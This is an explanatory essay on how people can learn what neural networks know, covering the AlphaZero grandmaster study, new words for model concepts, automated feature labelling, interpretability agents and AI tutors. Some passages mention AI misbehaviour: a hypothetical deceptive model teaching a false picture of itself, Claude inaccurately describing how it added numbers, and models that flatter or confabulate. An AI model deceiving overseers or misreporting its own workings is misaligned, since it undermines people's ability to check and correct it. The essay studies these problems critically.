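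1. For two hours, each player solved puzzles for three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept.
2. For one hour, the player studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play.
3. For two hours, the player solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting the repeats in the second phase. Nobody told the players what the concepts were, and each player had a different set. The timings come from an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). The journal version gives the number of puzzles solved.

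| Player | Before studying | After studying | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | 11 |

The journal version lists the fourth player's final score as 7 of 15, but its reported gain of 6 percentage points fits a total of 16 puzzles, as does the earlier version's score of 44% (7 of 16). With either total, the player solved one more puzzle than before.

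Players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how far luck might have shifted the average) of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles can't produce one below about 0.32. With that minimum, the average would be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, so luck is still an unlikely explanation, but a much likelier one than if the standard error were 0.12. In a cruder check, if gains and losses were equally likely, at least 8 of the 10 concepts that changed would show a gain about 5% of the time.

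### Did they learn the concepts?

The puzzles were in effect a simulation test, because players had to predict what AlphaZero would do in positions they hadn't seen before. An answer counted as correct only if the move matched AlphaZero's and the player's reasoning was right, though a different move might sometimes be about as good. The earlier version of the paper describes one puzzle that turned out to be flawed.

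The first and third phases also used different puzzles. The researchers divided them at random, so neither set was harder by design. But with only four puzzles per concept, one easy puzzle changes the score by 25 percentage points.

The most serious weakness is the lack of a control group. After an hour looking at AlphaZero's solutions, a player would have noticed that the natural move was often wrong, and she could have scored better in the third phase just by distrusting her first idea, without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with top players, who routinely look beyond the obvious moves. Still, these players had missed three-quarters of the solutions in the first phase, so they had plenty of room to benefit from a general hint.

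A control group could have spent the hour on random positions from AlphaZero's games, as some of the student networks did. People can learn from a program's play without anyone looking inside it. *Computers and chess masters* describes research on Go players. The quality of their decisions had been fairly constant until a free program of this kind came out in early 2017, and within two years it had improved by about two percentage points. Players in the Korean army, who had no access to such programs, showed no significant improvement.

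The grandmasters also saw only positions and moves, not AlphaZero's activations. AlphaZero's internals affected the lesson only by determining which examples they saw. Choosing examples this way clearly helped the student networks, but nobody has tested whether it helps people. The grandmasters might have learned as much from a dozen other surprising moves by AlphaZero.

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) did use a control group in its study of 1,155 ordinary participants. People collected points by making ten moves through a network of links, some of which took points away. The best strategy was to accept losses early to reach links worth 400 points each. A learning program found this strategy within five minutes, but only one of the 600 people in the all-human groups found it.

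The researchers arranged the participants in five generations, each learning from the one before. In 15 populations, three copies of the program were included in only the first generation. People learned the strategy by watching and copying moves, and in nine of these populations it lasted to the final generation. Between 30% and 50% of people in the later generations described it in writing. Every puzzle was different, so they had learned a general strategy rather than a particular route. This makes it plausible that the grandmasters also learned something general, although "accept early losses" is far simpler than AlphaZero's concepts.

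### Knowing what a network knows

Schut and colleagues suggest two reasons why the players missed AlphaZero's moves. First, people have strong expectations about which ideas matter in a position, while AlphaZero puts less weight on the value of the pieces and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. In one position, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened king, and most players would press the attack. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and regroups on the other side, which is the only way to keep the advantage. Second, a person tries to beat a particular opponent, who may be tired or short of time, while AlphaZero learned to find the best move.

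These explanations are about chess, and so is what the grandmasters learned. A player who has absorbed the idea behind the queen sacrifice may be able to predict AlphaZero's move in a new position and explain the plan to another player. She doesn't know which neurons represent the idea, how earlier layers detect that it applies, or how it changes the choice of move. If a researcher suppressed the direction v, the player would have no basis for predicting what AlphaZero would play instead. Schut and colleagues found a direction associated with the chosen lines, but they didn't trace the circuit that computes it and uses it to choose a move.

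Learning the knowledge in a network is different from learning how the network works. A chess pupil can learn her teacher's ideas without learning anything about the teacher's brain. Someone could also trace every step a model takes from "Dallas" to "Austin" and learn no geography, because she already knew the capital of Texas. By the definition of understanding used for the Dallas circuit, the grandmasters passed the part of the test that involves predicting what the model does, but nobody tested whether they could predict the effects of interventions.

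The study is therefore some evidence that people can overcome a knowledge limit even when a network's ideas are new to them. It provides little evidence about capacity limits, because nobody had to follow a mechanism with many interacting parts. The teaching also took a lot of work, with four world-class players spending about 20 hours between them on 13 concepts and improving on eight.

### Why grandmasters?

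Schut and colleagues chose top players because they thought that only people at the edge of human knowledge could learn something just beyond it. They borrowed this idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a zone between what a learner can do alone and what she can do with help. A beginner who saw the queen sacrifice would notice only that White had lost a queen. A grandmaster already knows why an advanced pawn can weaken a king, so she only has to learn the new combination. She can also take in the position almost at a glance, because she has spent years learning chunks.

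The student networks also had to know chess already, because the game is too complex for a network to learn from a few puzzles.

But the grandmaster study included no weaker players, so it can't show that this much expertise was necessary. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that both amateur and professional Go players have noticeably improved with AI tutors. Brinkmann and colleagues' participants needed no expertise, though in early pilot studies most people failed to learn the strategy even when they saw it. Expertise may also get in the way. Of the four grandmasters, the one who started with no correct answers gained the most and the one with the best starting total gained the least, although results from four people given different puzzles can't establish a pattern.

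The players were experts in chess, not neural networks. The "experts" in the tests with photographs did know about networks, but this gave them no clear advantage. If a medical model used an unfamiliar idea about heart disease, a cardiologist might be the best person to learn it, though an interpretability researcher might be needed to find the examples and trace the computation. Training one person to do both jobs would take much longer.

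### New words for a model's concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples, so Schut and colleagues did not have to put the concepts into words. But people who want to discuss a concept need some way to refer to it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that researchers should invent new words for machines' concepts. (Kim also worked on the AlphaZero study.) They compare such words to the Dutch *gezelligheid*, which means a cosy, friendly warmth that takes a whole phrase to describe in English.

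A new word can also prevent a false sense of understanding. Researchers found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". The name suggests that the model's concept of sentiment matches ours. An unfamiliar name would remind people that they still have to find out where the two differ.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that people may be able to describe any new concept at length with existing words, but they argue for new words because long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. Someone who has the word "house" can easily form "houseboat". They also argue that a complete map of a model's circuits wouldn't make new words unnecessary, because the map would be too large to make, and a full wiring diagram of a worm's nervous system hasn't given biologists a full understanding of the worm.

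They also propose a way to teach a new word to a model. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers. The researchers add a made-up word and train only its list, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In one experiment, they had Google's Gemma model score its own answers, then trained a new word to make Gemma produce the kind of answer it scored highly. Gemma gave its answers an average of 3.8 out of 5 when the prompt asked for answers that were "extremely" this word, and 3.2 when it asked for "extremely not".

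Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as short answers, flattery and wrong answers, then asked the model what the words meant. To check a definition, they put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether the model behaved the same way. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples. Long definitions, which a second model compiled from the first model's answers to a questionnaire, closed 83%.

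Definitions that work on a model can still mislead a person. Gemma offered "lack" when asked for synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers. When the researchers then asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also gave much shorter answers. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Gemma also described its new word for wrong answers as meaning truncated sentences or random characters. The full definition produced wrong answers even better than the word did, but a person reading that description would expect gibberish.

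A definition can pass this test without helping anyone understand the model, because only the model is tested. Neither paper tested whether people could learn the new words. The alien experiments suggest that unfamiliar names would slow people down at first, and a name alone gives no information about the concept.

Researchers could test this by combining the two approaches. One group would study 20 answers a model gave when its prompt contained a new word, next to 20 it gave without the word. A second group would read the model's definition of the word instead, and a third would get neither. Everyone would then see new pairs of answers and pick the one given with the word in the prompt. For a word like "lack", the first group would probably do best.

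## AI systems as labellers, summarisers and tutors

Researchers, not AlphaZero, planned the grandmasters' lessons. They picked the puzzles, and the players made sense of the solutions on their own. A language model could take over more of this work as a labeller that names features in bulk, a summariser that condenses a circuit into a short account, or a tutor that teaches a person to read the material herself. Only the tutor has to make the person more skilled, so a laboratory could use labellers and summarisers for years without anyone there getting better at reading graphs.

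### A million features

Labellers are attractive because of the labour limit. The people who studied features on photographs of birds took about 12.5 minutes per feature. At that speed, a million features would take

1,000,000 × 12.5 / 60 ≈ 208,000 hours

which is about 130 working years of 1,600 hours each. Training that doubled a reader's speed would still leave 65. This is an illustration, not a forecast, since those participants were new to the task and had to do more than write a label. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number. Someone who needed only one minute for each of the 30 million features in the tool used on Claude 3.5 Haiku would take more than 300 years.

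The program by Patel and colleagues uses a language model to describe and group about 585 features for some 60 cents, or a tenth of a cent each. At that rate a million features would cost around $1,000, so the quality of the labels matters more than their cost.

### How a machine labels a feature

Most automated labelling follows a procedure that OpenAI researchers published in 2023. Barez and colleagues describe the main steps:

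1. **Collect.** Software finds passages on which the feature is strongly active.
2. **Propose.** A language model reads them and writes a short description, such as "Python code that reads or writes files".
3. **Predict.** Another model sees only the description and some new passages, and predicts how active the feature will be on each word.
4. **Score.** Software compares the predictions with the feature's true activity. A low score means that the description needs another attempt.

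The score is a correlation:

r = Σ(t − t̄)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(t − t̄)² · Σ(p − p̄)²)

Here t is the true activity on a word, p is the predicted activity, and t̄ and p̄ are their averages. Suppose a feature has an activity of 8 on "Texas", 4 on "Dallas", and 0 on "the" and "is". Given the label "the word Texas", a model might predict 10 on "Texas" and 0 on the other words, which scores 0.87. Given "Texas and its cities", it might predict 10 on "Texas", 5 on "Dallas" and 0 on the other two, which scores a perfect 1.

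This is a simulation test in which a machine replaces the person. The first label scored well even though it missed Dallas, so a good score can hide a mistake that matters a great deal to someone tracing how the model gets from Dallas to Austin.

*DECODE* (2026) notes that models that write labels are prone to unfaithful explanations. Sometimes, though, the problem lies in the feature itself. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new passages like those that activated a feature, then checked whether these activated it too. Of 1,347 features that looked highly interpretable by the usual score, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poor imitation by the language model doesn't explain these results, since human judges found 79% of the passages that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable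 from the originals, compared with 83% for genuine examples.

For some features, a reader will often be wrong to assume that the labelled content is absent when the feature is inactive. For example, she will naturally take an inactive "harmful requests" feature to mean that nobody has made a harmful request. Tian and colleagues also found that features were less reliable on average in autoencoders with longer lists of features.

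Machine labels can nevertheless score as well as human ones. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a program to label groups of a model's own units by tracing which earlier words drove them and which next words they promoted. On questions about state capitals, machine and human labels predicted the earlier words about equally well (0.774 and 0.779), and machine labels predicted the promoted words better (0.812 against 0.648). The comparison is biased towards the machine, though, because the program proposes several labels for each group and keeps the one that scores highest on the same prompts it used to write them.

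### From labels to a short account

Even with labels, a reader still has hundreds of points to make sense of. After labelling, the program by Patel and colleagues gives a language model the 50 most influential features and prompts it to form named groups. The model then sorts the rest, 50 at a time, and merges groups that mean the same thing. For 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the program found a group for the middle step, such as Texas. It missed the relevant features in two of the other three, and in the third the graph contained none.

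The program reads only the descriptions, ignoring where each feature sits in the model and how the features influence one another. That was enough for capitals, but on arithmetic its labels were too coarse to capture the structure researchers already knew about.

Birardi and Paulo's program uses fixed rules to group features by how they respond to a few extra prompts. On the Dallas graph, it puts 458 features into eight groups, which carry 53% of the influence from the input words to the answer. The hand-made version has five groups that carry 30%, so it leaves out much more of the mechanism.

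They tested the groups by trying to change the model's answer. For each of the other 49 states, they suppressed that state's groups, strengthened the ones for Texas, and checked whether the model now answered "Austin". It did for 40 states with the machine's Texas groups and 38 with the human ones, effectively a tie. Random sets of features never worked. The machine's groups were less reliable on other questions: swaps worked 78% of the time for book authors, 42% for company founders, and 19% for painters' first names.

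A summariser can also help people choose what to read. Patel and colleagues had their program annotate 1,000 graphs made from Wikipedia sentences, which would have taken 1,000 to 2,000 hours by hand. Another model rated how interesting each graph was. The researchers looked at ten and found two worth reporting. In one, the model being studied had to continue a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North". Features for rivers were active before it wrote "Fork", although the sentence never mentions water. This method is good for finding examples, but it can't reliably show that something is absent, because nobody examined the other 990 graphs.

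It isn't known whether these summaries help people. Patel and colleagues compared their groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs, using language models as the judges. A model given a description of a group could pick out the passages that activated it about 82% of the time, for both kinds of group. People may not be able to use the same descriptions, as with Gemma's word "lack".

### Agents that run the experiments

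Unlike the programs above, which work from a fixed set of data, an agent decides which experiments to run and writes the code for them. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) built an agent that studies the parts of a circuit one by one. It observes each part, forms a hypothesis, designs an intervention to test it, and tries another hypothesis if the first fails. They tested the agent on 84 of the InterpBench models, whose circuits were planted, so its explanations can be checked against known answers.

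| Language model running the agent | Role of each part correct | Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | Overall task correct | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The first column of scores overstates the agents' ability. They had to choose among five roles, but 72 of the 163 parts had the same role, so an agent that always chose it would have scored 44%. The descriptions are a harder test, and even the best agent scored only 0.59 on them. The circuits were also tiny, with two parts on average. Newer models would probably do better.

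The stronger models usually formed hypotheses that fitted their observations. They went wrong later, when they planned incomplete tests, wrote code that failed, or never settled whether a hypothesis was right. Claude correctly explained eight of ten parts of a natural circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, so the method isn't confined to planted circuits.

Scoring agents on natural circuits is difficult because the only reference answers are analyses that experts have published. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* looked competitive with experts on six of these analyses, but the model behind it showed signs of having memorised at least one and could guess others from superficial clues. The experts' analyses weren't always reliable either. One described a component as attending to the previous word, but across 150 new passages, that word got most of the component's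 attention in only 42% of cases. Letting the agent design its own experiments gave no consistent advantage over giving the same model a fixed set of results.

### Turning activations into sentences

Anthropic's tool that invented the "white jacket" does without a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain that it consists of two language models. One, the verbaliser, turns activations h into a written description. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations as ĥ. Training rewards them for making

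‖h − ĥ‖²

as small as possible. The finished tools recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Nothing in the formula requires a description to be true, as long as it helps the reconstructor.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found high error rates in four such tools that Anthropic had released for other companies' models. A language model split each description into claims and compared them with the text that the model under study had been reading. The text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims. But another model, which saw only the descriptions, correctly answered 79% to 86% of questions about features of the text such as its topic, tense and sentiment.

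Both results are possible because the false details often appear within a correct theme. For example, one text said that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the subject was somebody's real name, but gave it as Kristopher Ellis, followed by two more wrong names. Under this check, a true claim about what the model was planning to write could also count as unsupported if the text didn't mention it.

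Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise people to read the descriptions for their themes, and to give more weight to claims that recur over several neighbouring words. Read this way, the descriptions helped researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions kept referring to Russian well before the reply began, as if the model had identified it as the user's real language. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

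Better training can reduce the errors. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final phase of training in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Accuracy rose substantially, but when they used these rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also found that the descriptions can bring out information that a model has but can't report. Qwen3-8B, a small model, usually dated books more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the books' text.

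Such tools have done worse on a task closer to a simulation test. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues, who tried several methods of reading activations, including this one. None was better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Fluent descriptions of a model's internals may therefore make a reader feel that she understands the model without improving her predictions.

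### Checking the labels

Somebody has to find the mistakes that AI labellers make. Barez and colleagues warn that a labelling model can repeat the same error across every feature it analyses, whereas human investigators are at least partly independent of one another. They also warn that output that looks rigorous encourages people to trust it too much. Among other safeguards, they suggest that experts review a random sample of perhaps 5%.

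Five percent of a million features is 50,000, which would take six and a half working years at 12.5 minutes each. Doubling a reader's speed would save a small team months here, though it made little practical difference to 130 years of work. A team that only wants the overall error rate could check 400 random labels in about 83 hours and know the rate to within about five percentage points, but it wouldn't know which of the other labels were wrong. Automation therefore leaves trained readers less work but makes their skill matter more, because one mistake in a check can let through thousands of bad labels.

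### A model that teaches

An AI tutor would aim to make people better at understanding models themselves. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose what they call agentic interpretability, in which a language model helps people understand that same model. It would take the initiative instead of only answering questions, talk with the person over many turns, and build up a picture of what she knows and where she is confused, while she builds a better picture of the model.

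In their chess example, a tutor based on AlphaZero could notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, then choose puzzles just beyond what she can do alone. She could ask questions as she went. They also imagine researchers talking to a model while altering its activations, much as surgeons talk to awake patients during brain surgery.

One objection is that a deceptive model could teach people a false picture of itself. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may then be the wrong tool, and they think direct inspection may suit high-stakes safety work better. They add that a deceptive model would struggle to stay consistent through long questioning, especially if researchers could compare its answers with its internals. That is plausible but untested, and a model might remember its earlier answers better than its questioner does.

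Honest models can mislead people too. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one. It had actually used parallel paths, so a student who believed this explanation would have made wrong predictions about the effects of suppressing a feature.

Conversation may also never reach an important behaviour, because it follows the person's interests and the model's predictions about them. Kim and colleagues concede this as a trade-off. It matters less when teaching someone a concept than when trying to rule out a hidden danger.

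Kim and colleagues discuss evaluation more than any other difficulty. The person's replies determine what the model explains next, so the person is part of the method, and two people will get different lessons. This makes results hard to reproduce and the effect of any one change hard to isolate. They suggest using language models as stand-ins for people where appropriate, and measuring results such as whether someone fixes a faulty model faster. But testing a stand-in can't show what a person has learned. Human teachers also adapt their lessons to each pupil, and researchers can still compare teaching methods by assigning pupils at random and giving everyone the same exam. They could use the same approach to test what people understand after talking to a model.

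The tutor could also be a separate model from the one under study. It could teach with planted circuits, track which parts a learner gets wrong, and choose the next exercise based on those errors. It would then fill the teacher's role in Ericsson's fifth criterion, though the learner's score should still come from the experiments rather than the tutor's assessment.

Nanda gave similar advice to the podcast host Robert Wiblin. He thinks learners are too passive when they ask a language model to summarise a paper, because they can't easily tell whether they have understood it. He recommends asking the model for exercises, or summarising the paper oneself, and then getting feedback. Because models tend to flatter, he also suggests asking for blunt criticism. His advice is based on his experience as a researcher rather than on a measured effect on learning.

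### Does AI help build skill or replace it?

In the closest experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a code library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without it, and those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The assistant users had finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need most when their job is to check a machine's work.

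Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it conceptual questions or asked it to explain its code averaged 65% or more, while those who left the coding or debugging to it averaged below 40%. But the groups were small and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may simply have asked better questions. Even the successful users did no better than was typical for people without an assistant.

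There seems to be no comparable experiment with interpretability researchers. If they learn as the programmers did, someone who reads a hundred graphs that a machine has already sorted may never learn to sort one, but she might learn a good deal if the machine showed her its groups only after she had tried to sort the graphs herself.

### Taking the assistant away

The decisive test is whether people can predict new cases without the assistant. Researchers could randomly assign newcomers to three groups, each of which would train for 20 hours. One group would study graphs with machine-written labels and summaries. Another would work with an AI tutor that set exercises and responded to mistakes. The third would make predictions about the same models and see the results, without AI help. Everyone would then get unfamiliar planted circuits and predict the effects of removing or changing particular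 parts. They could keep the graphs and their own notes but would have no AI help.

Each person should also take a similar test with the assistant, and the assistant should take it alone. Suppose guessing would get 50 of 100 predictions right, and the assistant alone gets 85. If people who had used summaries scored 85 with the assistant and 52 without it, they would have learned almost nothing and not improved on its score. If the tutored group scored 88 with it and 72 without it, they would have learned to make some predictions themselves and perhaps caught a few of its errors. A second test a month later would show whether the skill had lasted.

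The researchers could add labelled graphs for people whose job will be to check machines, and make one label in ten wrong. Because they had planted the circuits, they would know which labels a reader should reject.
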